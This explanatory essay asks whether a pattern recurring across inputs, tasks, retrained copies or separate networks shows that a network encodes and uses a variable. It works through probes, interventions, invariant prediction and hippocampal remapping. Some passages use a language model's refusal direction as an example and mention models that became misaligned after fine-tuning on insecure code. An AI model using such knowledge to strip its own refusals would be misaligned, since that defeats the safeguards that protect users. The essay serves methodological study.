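# Recurrence of a distributed representation pattern across environments as evidence that a network encodes a variable

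## What it means for a pattern to recur, and what that is meant to show

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, often find that a pattern spread over many units of a network tracks some variable, such as the location of a goal in a maze or the truth of a statement. They then look for the same pattern in new inputs, a new maze, or a different network. If they find it, they tend to take this as evidence that the network encodes the variable, and sometimes that the network uses it. Neuroscientists reason similarly about brains, and people in both fields disagree about how strong this evidence is.

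A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. The activations of a layer with d units form a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Most of the argument about recurrence relies on geometry in that space.

### Ripe apples in a layer of four units

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a toy case in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Put a small artificial network in the participant's place. It takes a photograph of an apple and outputs "eat" or "leave", and one of its layers has four units. On average those units have activations (3, 2, 1, 2) for ripe apples and (1, 0, 3, 0) for unripe ones. (These numbers are invented.)

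Subtracting the second list from the first gives (2, 2, −2, 2), and scaling that to length one gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is a direction in the layer's activations. An apple's score along this direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry. The average ripe apple scores 3 and the average unripe one scores −1. A rule that calls an apple ripe when it scores above 1 is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a variable from activations.

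Each of the four units differs between ripe and unripe apples, but combining them distinguishes the apples more reliably. Suppose that the activations scatter around their averages independently, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold on any single unit then misclassifies about 16% of apples, while a threshold on the direction misclassifies about 2%. A distributed representation is a pattern like this one, which carries a variable that no single unit carries alone or, in this mild case, carries reliably. Some variables need more than one direction. A position on a floor needs at least two, and all the mixtures of those directions form a subspace.

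The probe shows that ripeness is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations. Testing whether the network uses the pattern requires an intervention, which means changing activations inside the network and observing the effect on its output. One intervention removes the direction by subtracting the component along it from each apple's activations, after which both averages become (1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5). If the network still eats the ripe apples and leaves the unripe ones, its output did not depend on that direction. Other interventions add the direction to an unripe apple's activations or swap the components along it between two apples.

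A pattern is a causal encoding of a variable if it tracks the variable and the variable affects the output through it. A by-product also tracks the variable in every environment, but no later computation that affects the output uses it. Pohl and colleagues include a by-product in their toy case, a brain area that picks up spill-over activity from the area representing ripeness but plays no part in the decision. An artificial network could likewise contain units that copy the ripeness pattern but have no working connections onward. A probe could decode ripeness from these units as well as from the units that affect the decision.

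People do not always use "representation" for the same side of this divide. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. It does not pick one of these as the correct meaning, but it does say that a state the system could use is not necessarily one it does use, and that a decodable state can be causally inert.

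### Four things called an environment

An environment is a setting in which someone looks for the pattern, and the word covers four different things:

1. Another set of inputs. The same network sees photographs from a different orchard, or a language model reads true and false statements on a different subject.
2. Another world or task. The same network has to find its way through a maze with a new layout, or sorts apples for cider instead of for eating.
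3. Another training set for the same starting model. Copies of one network receive further training on different data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compare language models in this way, after further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code.
4. A separately trained network, with its own random starting point.

A pattern recurs if its relation to the variable holds again in a new test, for example if activations again lie further along the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) when the apple is ripe. This relation may fail to recur, whereas the units and the direction are present in both tests regardless of the result. The network's weights stay the same when the inputs or task change, so unit 3 is the same unit with the same connections, and the direction is only a list of four numbers.

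That relation can break while every unit stays where it was. Suppose the first orchard grows a kind of apple that turns red as it ripens. A direction that responds to redness will pass for a ripeness direction there, and Pohl and colleagues give this as their example of what goes wrong when an analysis leaves out a relevant feature. Their remedy is to vary ripeness and colour independently, using apples that may still be green when ripe. A thousand more photographs from the red-apple orchard would count as another set of inputs, and the pattern would recur in them beautifully, and this would say next to nothing about ripeness. A second environment is only as good a test as the correlations it breaks. (Statisticians have built a formal method on this thought, invariant prediction, which uses stability across environments to pick out causes.)

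Retrained copies inherit their unit numbering from the starting model, so comparing unit 3 across them still makes sense, but the units correspond only to some degree because training has shifted the weights. The numbering is arbitrary between separately trained networks, since shuffling a layer's units along with their connections would not change what the network computes. A direction in one such network therefore has no meaningful angle to a direction in another without a way to match the two networks. Baker and colleagues describe two ways around this. Representational similarity analysis compares which pairs of inputs look alike inside each network, and it addresses whether information is in a usable format. Neural stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of the other and measures how well the hybrid performs, so it also addresses whether later layers actually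 use the information.

### Refitting the pattern, or moving it

The refit-and-compare test estimates the pattern separately in two environments, A and B, and measures how similar the estimates are, usually by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The transfer test applies the estimate from A unchanged in B and measures how well it predicts the variable there. A common score for transfer is the AUROC. If the variable is ripeness, this is the probability that a randomly chosen ripe apple scores higher than a randomly chosen unripe one. Guessing gives 0.5.

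It is tempting to treat these tests as interchangeable. Two units are enough to show that they are not.

Suppose that unit 1 tracks ripeness in both orchards and unit 2 is always zero. A probe's weight on unit 2 then doesn't affect its score, so training may leave that weight at any value. If the probe from A has weights (1, 2) and the probe from B has weights (1, −2), each apple gets the same score from both probes, so transfer is perfect. But the cosine between the two weight vectors is −0.6, which looks like a failure to recur.

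In another case, unit 2 is silent in orchard A but varies with the light in orchard B, with a standard deviation of 20. Ripeness moves unit 1 from −1 to +1 with hardly any noise. The best probe in B has weights (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0.2) was as good as any in A, and its cosine with the best probe in B is 0.98. But in B, its small weight on unit 2 adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the difference of 2 that ripeness produces, and the AUROC falls to 0.64.

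Real networks leave room for both mishaps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a layer of 8,192 dimensions, and the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 of them. That leaves thousands of nearly silent dimensions in which two probes can disagree at no cost. Across pairs of their datasets, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the comparison to more models, layers and subjects, and there the figure ran from 72% down to 6%. Their alternative weights the cosine between directions u and v by Σ, the covariance of the activations in B:

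$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Dimensions along which the data barely vary then have little effect on the result. In the toy cases, the calculation gives 1 for the pair whose plain cosine was −0.6 and 0.24 for the pair whose plain cosine was 0.98. On real activations, it accounted for at least 93% of the variation in transfer in every condition tested. However, it needs labelled data from B, which could be used to run the transfer test directly. It also works less well (79%) for directions found by subtracting one class average from another, a common method that the apple example used.

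Negative results on either test are weaker evidence than they look, partly because of silent dimensions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) includes another reason in its catalogue of gaps between evidence and claim. A variable may occupy a subspace, so that probes fitted to different datasets pick out different directions within it, each capturing part of the variable. Datasets may also share a direction even when probes fail to transfer between them. Ying and colleagues found pairs of datasets between which probes did not transfer, although a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

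### What chance alone would give

A cosine is hard to interpret without a null, the value expected if there were nothing to find. The usual null is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, and *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives its typical size. Both directions have length 1. Since no direction in the space is special, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each has expected value 1/d. Since the cosine has mean zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

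In a layer of 5,120 units, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014, so a cosine of 0.8 is about 57 standard deviations from zero. Under the exact distribution, given in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the probability of a cosine at least that large is below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. Li and colleagues describe an earlier claim that directions from models retrained on different harmful datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8. They dispute how general that result is, but chance alignment between random directions could not have produced it in a layer of similar width. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that random low-dimensional subspaces are also almost perpendicular, at about 88.7° apart in about 4,000 dimensions.

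But this null is very easy to reject. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.020 for layers of 2,560 units and 0.016 for layers of 4,096, so a cosine of only 0.05 is 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations from zero. In one of the models it covers, directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them had no effect on the model's behaviour.

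Directions are estimated from activations, which vary mostly along a few dimensions, so comparing them with fully random directions can be misleading. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares the fully random null, which preserves only the scale of the data, with two stricter ones. The first draws random directions from within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The second keeps the actual pairs of examples behind a direction and randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, which is meant to destroy the link with the label and preserve everything else. The choice of null matters a great deal. In eight dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.35 and reaches 0.8, positive or negative, about once in a hundred tries, which is unlikely but not extraordinarily so.

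A null also doesn't show how similar two estimates of the same variable's pattern should be. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports directions for emotions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. When the directions came from separate halves of the speakers, the agreement between the two anger directions was only 0.65, and the agreement between anger and surprise was 0.60. A reader who saw only the 0.60 might well conclude that the anger direction had recurred. When the directions came from all ten speakers, different emotions looked even more similar, but roughly a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices. Patterns from two orchards could likewise look similar partly because the same camera photographed both.

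### Three explanations and what recurrence does to them

Suppose the null was fair and the pattern recurred anyway. Before the second test, the pattern could have been a causal encoding, a by-product, or an accident of the first dataset, with assumed starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A causal encoding and a by-product would each very probably recur, say with probability 0.9, while an accident would almost never recur, say with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching probability of recurrence and divides by the total, here 0.544.

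| Explanation | Before | Probability of recurrence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal encoding | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.496 |
| By-product | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.496 |
| Accident of the first dataset | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but the overall result doesn't depend much on their exact values. Recurrence nearly rules out an accident and leaves the other two explanations equally probable, as they were at the start. A third and a fourth environment would not help distinguish them, because each multiplies both by the same 0.9. Recurrence is still evidence that the network uses the pattern, since it raises that probability from 0.3 to nearly 0.5, but it can't raise it past 0.5 from this starting point.

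Whether the two figures of 0.9 should differ depends on the environment. With retrained copies or separately trained networks, training could keep a pattern in place if the output depends on it but let an unused pattern drift. This gives some reason to assign by-products a lower probability of recurring. If that probability were 0.6, the posterior for a causal encoding would be about 0.59, and further independent recurrences would raise it. New inputs to a frozen network give no such reason, because the same weights compute the by-product again. A by-product that is simply a copy of a used pattern will recur whenever the original does, in any of the four senses.

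The 0.01 is at least as doubtful. It rests on the assumption that the second environment does not share the quirk that produced the pattern in the first. If the two environments share the camera or the voices, 0.5 might be a better figure, and the probability of an accident would then still be 0.27.

Unlike recurrence, an intervention can test the two remaining explanations against each other because they predict different results. Suppose that removing the pattern changes the output in the expected way with probability 0.8 if the network uses the pattern, and 0.05 if it doesn't (perhaps through side effects of an imprecise removal). These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. Starting from the last column of the table, one positive result would raise the probability of causal encoding from 0.496 to about 0.94.

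### Where recurrence stands on Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would B have been different had A been different?). Evidence at one rung is not enough to support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability. Their worked example is refusal, where researchers want to know what in a language model's activations causes it to decline some requests.

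To test for association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused each one, and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal or even represent it. The same data could arise if an earlier layer carried some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

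An intervention overwrites the activations with chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃). If refusals become more or less frequent, then intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues note that this doesn't show that it is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways might also produce refusals, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model.

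A counterfactual question is about a single run. If the model complied with a harmful request, the question is what change to its activations would have made it refuse that time. Answering it requires a model of everything that must stay fixed while the activations change, and ordinary interventions do not provide one.

Either test of recurrence establishes only an association. If a probe can read refusal from a model's activations in ten datasets, then refusal (y) and the activations (h) are associated in all ten, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Repetition rules out flukes, and it rules out some confounders if the datasets differ in the right ways, but no amount of it is equivalent to an intervention, do(). Joshi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed probe-readable information from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its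 word predictions. How accurately a probe read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on that property. Running the same probes on a second body of text would not have revealed this.

Ordinary research vocabulary makes the step easy to miss. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported, and "encodes" was one of the verbs that allowed this reading. They acknowledge that researchers may use such verbs out of convention, so the count measures how the claims can be read rather than what the researchers meant.

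Evidence from recurrence need not be merely correlational. A researcher can repeat an intervention in each new environment, for example by removing the refusal direction under new prompts or in a retrained copy of the model. If the results agree, they show that the effect holds across those environments, which a single intervention cannot show. Joshi and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the things that would strengthen the case that a direction is a causal variable inside the model, and not just something that happens to change its behaviour when manipulated.

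## Invariant prediction: when stability across environments identifies a cause

Recurrence alone establishes an association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) sets out a statistical method, usually called invariant causal prediction, that can infer causes from stability across environments. It can do this because something changed between the environments, either through an experiment or naturally, and each change acts as an intervention on some of the variables.

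Invariant prediction starts with a target variable Y and a list of candidate predictors, some of which may be direct causes of Y. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same however much we disturb the other variables, because the mechanism that produces Y is unchanged. If we leave out a cause or include an effect, the relation usually shifts. The method therefore searches for relations that do not shift and uses them to infer the causes of Y.

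### Test every set, then take what the survivors share

1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set. In each environment, regress Y on the set, which means finding the weights that predict Y with the smallest squared error.
2. Test whether the weights and the distribution of the residuals (the errors that remain) are the same in every environment. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the intersection, meaning the predictors that belong to every surviving set.

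Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first predicts each environment's data from a regression fitted to all the others and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. The second fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals across environments, which is faster but ignores the uncertainty in the fitted weights.

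Write S\* for the true set of direct causes and Ŝ for the set that comes out. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

S\* passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains nothing outside S\*. This guarantee holds no matter how many tests on the other sets go wrong. The method rarely returns a false cause, but it can miss real ones and often returns nothing.

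All of this requires S\* itself to be invariant, which takes some assumptions. In the basic version, Y is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and the noise is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. Hidden variables that influence both Y and its causes generally break this. So does an environment that intervenes on Y itself, since that changes the very mechanism whose constancy the method relies on. For the same reason, researchers must not sort data into environments by Y or by anything that Y affects. Someone studying refusal could not put the prompts that a model refused in one environment and the prompts that it answered in another. (There are extensions to nonlinear relations and to some hidden variables, but the tests become harder to run.)

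### Two variables, two environments

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

Both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and the rest of the model stays the same. The variance of Y is then 2 in the first and 5 in the second. The slope of Y on X₂ is their covariance divided by the variance of X₂. The covariance equals the variance of Y, and the variance of X₂ is 1 larger, so the slope is 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second.

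| Set | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Residual variance, first and second | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 and 5 | No |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| {X₂} | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| {X₁, X₂} | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

In the last row, X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by a noise term of variance 1, so the best prediction of Y is their average, however widely X₁ varies. The pair is therefore perfectly stable and predicts Y better than X₁ does alone, even though X₂ is an effect of Y. Only the intersection step removes X₂ and correctly leaves {X₁}.

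If X₁ had variance 1 in both environments, all four sets would pass and their intersection would be empty. Randomly splitting one orchard's photographs in two produces such environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that random subsets of one dataset are not diverse environments because they follow the same distribution.

Environments that differ only in an effect of Y can show that this effect is not a cause of Y, but they can't reveal what the causes are. Suppose that X₁ keeps its variance of 1 and only the variance of N₂ changes, from 1 to 4. Both sets that contain X₂ fail, but the empty set passes because the distribution of Y has not changed, so the intersection is empty again.

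An intervention on the target causes a different problem. If the variance of N_Y rises from 1 to 4, the slope of Y on X₁ stays at 1 but the residual variance rises with it, so {X₁} fails, as do the other three sets. The method then returns no variables, so it doesn't name a false cause. A wrong set could also pass when the assumptions fail, though Peters and colleagues show that under some further conditions the result would still contain only direct or indirect causes of Y.

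They also tested the method on simulated data from 100 kinds of linear system. It kept the rate of false causes at or below the intended 5%, whereas the rate for each of the six alternatives reached 40% or more in some settings. This strictness reduced the method's power to detect true causes. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

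### A copy that nothing reads

Now let Y be the output of a neural network in which component B exactly copies the activation of component A. Y is computed from A and equals A plus noise of variance 1, which stands for the contribution of everything else in the network. B has no working connections onward, so it is a by-product. As before, the variance of A is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

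The empty set fails because the variance of the output rises from 2 to 5. The set {A} passes with a slope of 1, and {B} passes with the same slope because B's activations are identical to A's. {A, B} passes too, since any two weights that add up to 1 make the same predictions. The intersection of the passing sets is empty because {A} and {B} share no members, so the method rightly returns no cause.

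The inclusion of A matters here. A researcher who had found only B would test just the empty set and {B}, and the method would return B as a cause. Its guarantee would not apply, because the true cause would be missing from the candidates. Interpretability researchers are often in this position, since they usually find one direction that tracks a variable and then look for the same direction elsewhere.

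Further inputs to the same network cannot rule out any of the three sets, because B equals A on every input. Separating A from B requires an environment in which one changes without the other, and in this theory an intervention inside the network counts as an environment. Suppose that a researcher replaces A's activations with unrelated values of variance 4 and leaves B as it was. The slope of the output on A is still 1, but the slope on B drops from 1 to 0, so {B} fails. The sets {A} and {A, B} pass, the latter with weights 1 and 0, so the intersection is {A}. Replacing B alone would also eliminate {B}, but it would leave the output unchanged, so the empty set would pass unless a further environment changed the spread of A.

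Copies in real networks may be inexact, in which case ordinary data can in principle reveal them. If B equals A plus independent noise of variance 0.1, the slope of the output on B changes from 0.91 to 0.98 between environments. By my calculation, that difference reaches two standard errors at about 1,100 inputs per environment. With noise of variance 0.01, reaching two standard errors takes about 91,000 inputs per environment.

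The choice of environment also determines whether the condition on the target holds. New inputs and new tasks don't change a frozen network's weights, so the output depends on A in the same way throughout (although the rest of the network may contribute differently, which changes the noise). Further training changes the weights that connect A to the output, and a separately trained network has different weights, so both count as interventions on the target. For example, the method would reject a component that causes the output in two retrained copies if the slope is 1 in the first copy and 2 in the second.

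Probes run the regression in the other direction, predicting the variable from activations. Let Y be the ripeness of an apple and X₂ an activation that responds to ripeness with some noise. The best slope for predicting ripeness from the activation rises from 0.67 in the first orchard to 0.83 in the second, only because ripeness varies more in the second. The activation responds to ripeness in the same way in both. A change in a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the encoding changed.

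Fokoué (2026) still infers causation from stability without these qualifications, arguing in a proof in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that a feature whose relation to the target never changed would be "invariant and hence causal". Component B is a counterexample unless the environments include one in which B changes alone. Arjovsky and colleagues equate invariance with direct causation only when it holds across all the environments that valid interventions could produce, and a study includes just a few of those.

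### Learning the representation instead of listing the variables

Invariant causal prediction requires a list of meaningful variables, which a network layer does not provide. A layer of 5,120 units has over 22 billion sets of three units, and a distributed representation may involve far more than three. Worse, the relevant variable may be a weighted combination of units, which a list of individual units would not include.

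Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for training networks, learns the combination. It looks for a representation Φ, a function of the input, such that one predictor w on top of Φ is the best possible in every training environment at once. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that, for every } e \text{ and every other predictor } v,\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)$$

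For the usual measures of error, the constraint means that the expected value of Y given Φ is the same in all environments, wherever their values of Φ overlap. The values of Φ may become more or less common, as Dittrich and Kinne (2025) point out in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* when they define "invariant". The residuals may also change, so the method tolerates a target whose noise grows from one environment to the next. Invariant causal prediction would reject the true causes of such a target.

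Solving this exactly is hard, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ predict Y directly, multiplies the prediction by a number w, and penalises Φ if any environment would prefer a w other than 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

In the two-variable example, the predictor 0.75·X₂ has a high penalty because the best w is 0.89 in the first environment and 1.11 in the second. X₁ and the average of X₁ and X₂ both have no penalty, but the average has half the error. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore choose the average and keep the effect, X₂, because it has no intersection step to remove it. A third environment in which N₂ has variance 4 would rule out the average, because the best weights there are 0.8 on X₁ and 0.2 on X₂. The only linear predictors without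 a penalty in all three environments are X₁ and the useless constant zero.

The best-known demonstration uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training on the pooled data gave 17.1% test accuracy, and invariant risk minimisation gave 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0%.

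### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies across environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise it can combine environmental features into one whose relation to the label is stable across the training environments.

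For example, suppose that in one orchard ripe apples average +2 on redness and unripe ones −2, while size is uninformative. In a second orchard, size has those averages and redness is uninformative. Each feature has noise of variance 1. Neither feature has a stable relationship to ripeness, but the sum of redness and size averages +2 for ripe apples and −2 for unripe ones in both orchards. Classifying an apple as ripe when the sum is positive is therefore correct 92% of the time in each. In a third orchard, where ripe apples are greener than unripe ones, the same rule is correct 8% of the time. If the third orchard had been among the training environments, no weighting of redness and size would have been stable across all three.

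The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on almost all of the training data and switches to the unstable ones elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, so it looks invariant, but its accuracy falls to almost zero in a distant environment where the unstable correlations reverse. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

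Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of the method can fail even with unlimited data. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagreed 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The test loss was 0.18 for the exact method, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the version restricted to a linear w. All three made the same yes-or-no predictions, so they differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The example matters for probes, which are usually linear, because the same linear rule can be the best linear rule in every environment even when the underlying relation changes.

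Practical results have also been disappointing. In a 2021 comparison cited by Kamath and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original method, found that ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation did as well as any method designed for new environments. Researchers continue to propose variants. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on one called ZIN, which uses auxiliary information to learn how to divide the data into environments when nobody recorded where each example came from.

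### Choosing environments for an interpretability study

The theory implies that most of the work in a study of recurrence comes before the second test. A researcher who thinks that a direction tracks ripeness should first list what else it could be tracking, such as colour, size or the camera, and then find environments in which each suspected confounder relates differently to ripeness. The differences need not be large, since colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets of digits, but smaller differences take more data to detect.

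The confounders should also vary separately. If colour and size always change together, or if one becomes informative whenever the other stops being informative, a mixture of the two can be mistaken for ripeness. Under the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three one-dimensional confounders require at least four environments. For a deep network, that number is a rough guide at best. Their nonlinear result suggests that the environments must cover roughly the whole range of conditions the claim is meant to apply to.

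To rule out confounders inside the network, such as an unread copy, researchers need to create environments by intervening. For confounders outside the network, a study can report how strongly each one correlated with the variable in each environment, so readers can see which ones the second test could rule out.

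## Place cells and grid cells: what stays the same when an animal changes rooms

An experimenter can record the same neurons in a rat as it explores two different rooms. This tests the same network in two environments, except that the brain keeps learning between the tests. Place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex both track the animal's position, but they react very differently to a new room.

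John O'Keefe discovered place cells in the hippocampus in the early 1970s. He started from eight neurons that fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the testing platform and facing a particular way, according to the review *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*. A place cell typically has one or two regions where it is highly active, called place fields, which usually stay in the same place if the surroundings don't change. In another room, the same cell may stop firing or fire in an unrelated location, which neuroscientists call remapping. Moser, Roudi and colleagues (2014) include this in their definition of a place cell in *Grid cells and cortical representation*, writing that its firing patterns in different environments have "no discernible relationship".

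### Eleven rooms, eleven maps

Alme, Miao and colleagues (2014), in *Place cells in the hippocampus*, tested whether parts of the map would start to recur if a rat visited many similar rooms. Over two days, seven rats searched for food crumbs in square boxes one metre wide in 11 rooms, one familiar and ten new. The experimenters moved the same equipment from room to room and recorded 342 cells in CA3, a densely interconnected part of the hippocampus. Of these, 39% were silent in every box, 30% were active in one room and 13% were active in two.

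Alme and colleagues made a separate map of the cells' firing in each room. They divided each box into 400 squares, listed every cell's firing rate in each square, and correlated the lists for matching squares in two rooms. The correlation averaged 0.08 between different novel rooms and 0.65 between successive sessions in the same room. It was still 0.49 when a rat returned to a room after visiting several others, so unstable recordings can't explain the low correlation between rooms.

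The similarity between rooms was also tested against two null distributions, with different results. The first shuffled each cell's maps among the rooms, and the real similarity was indistinguishable from it. The second also shuffled maps among the cells, and the real median similarity was about 42% higher than the shuffled one. The difference came from a few very active cells. If all cells had been equally likely to be active in a room, the expected number active in six or more rooms would have been about 0.5, but the actual number was 21. These cells' fields lay in unrelated places from room to room, so only their tendency to fire carried over between rooms.

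A rat might also lose its sense of direction on the way to a new room, which could make two identical maps look unrelated because one is rotated. Rotating the maps in 90-degree steps to find the best match produced no more similarity than doing the same with shuffled maps. However, each rat had only about seven active cells per room on average, so a weak resemblance could have gone undetected.

CA3 may be an extreme case. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* reports that, in nine rats recorded in five rooms, place cells in CA1, the next stage of the hippocampus, had fields in more rooms than CA3 place cells did. Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025) found that CA1 remapping in mice follows a reliable pattern across animals, which models based on the distance and direction of nearby walls predict. Alme and colleagues kept the size and shape of the boxes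 nearly constant, so their experiment could not have shown much about how walls affect remapping.

### A conditioned blink in two enclosures

A rat that learns a task in one place can often perform it in another, even though its place cells have remapped. Wirtshafter, Solla and Disterhoft (2024), in *A universal hippocampal memory code across animals and environments*, looked for a pattern that could support this. Five rats heard a quarter-second tone and, half a second after it ended, received a brief shock to the eyelid. They learned to blink before the shock in a rectangular wire enclosure under white light (A), then moved to an oval enclosure with solid walls, red light and a scent of cloves (B). They blinked in time on 75% of trials in A and 78% in B.

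Miniature microscopes recorded about 460 CA1 cells per session, and an average of 132 cells appeared in both the last session in A and the first in B. Comparisons within a rat needed no alignment beyond these shared cells. Wirtshafter and colleagues used CEBRA, an algorithm that compresses the activity of many cells into a few dimensions with the help of labels, such as the rat's position or the phase of the trial. To test transfer, they trained decoders on the last session in A and applied them unchanged to another session in A and to B. The controls were decoders trained on shuffled labels.

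| What the decoder predicted | Another session in A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Beat the control in four rats, borderline in one | Did worse than the control in all five |
| Tone or shock period | Beat the control in all five | Beat the control in all five |
| Which of five segments of the trial | Beat the control in all five | Beat the control in all five |

The position decoder, by contrast, shows that the shared cells do not behave alike in every way across the two enclosures. Oddly, it does worse than chance in B. Wirtshafter and colleagues infer that the two spatial codes differ more than chance would predict, but the chance baseline, a decoder trained on shuffled positions, may have small errors just because it predicts positions near the middle of the enclosure.

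Different rats have no cells in common, a problem that also arises with separately trained artificial networks. Wirtshafter and colleagues built a separate CEBRA embedding (a compressed version of the neural activity) for each rat and scored how similar the embeddings were. CEBRA's standard score is computed by pairing moments that have the same label, fitting a linear map from one embedding to the other, and measuring how much of the variation the map explains. Embeddings from different rats were more alike than shuffled ones, and their similarity did not differ significantly from that between one rat's own sessions. This held for embeddings of two to ten dimensions. Chen, Manning and van der Meer had also aligned activity across rats, using geometric operations, and found that one rat's hippocampal activity helped to predict another's.

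The evidence for a shared task code is weaker than the word "universal" suggests. CEBRA uses the labels to arrange the embedding, so any two rats whose cells respond differently to a tone and a shock should yield embeddings with a similar layout. Shuffling the labels destroys that layout, so beating the shuffled control shows only that both rats' cells respond differently in different phases of the trial, which doesn't establish a common code. A better control would be an embedding of another signal with the same timing, such as eyelid muscle activity.

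The statistics are also weaker than they look. Some p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but they come from running each rat's model 500 times, which doesn't show whether the result would hold in rats other than the five studied.

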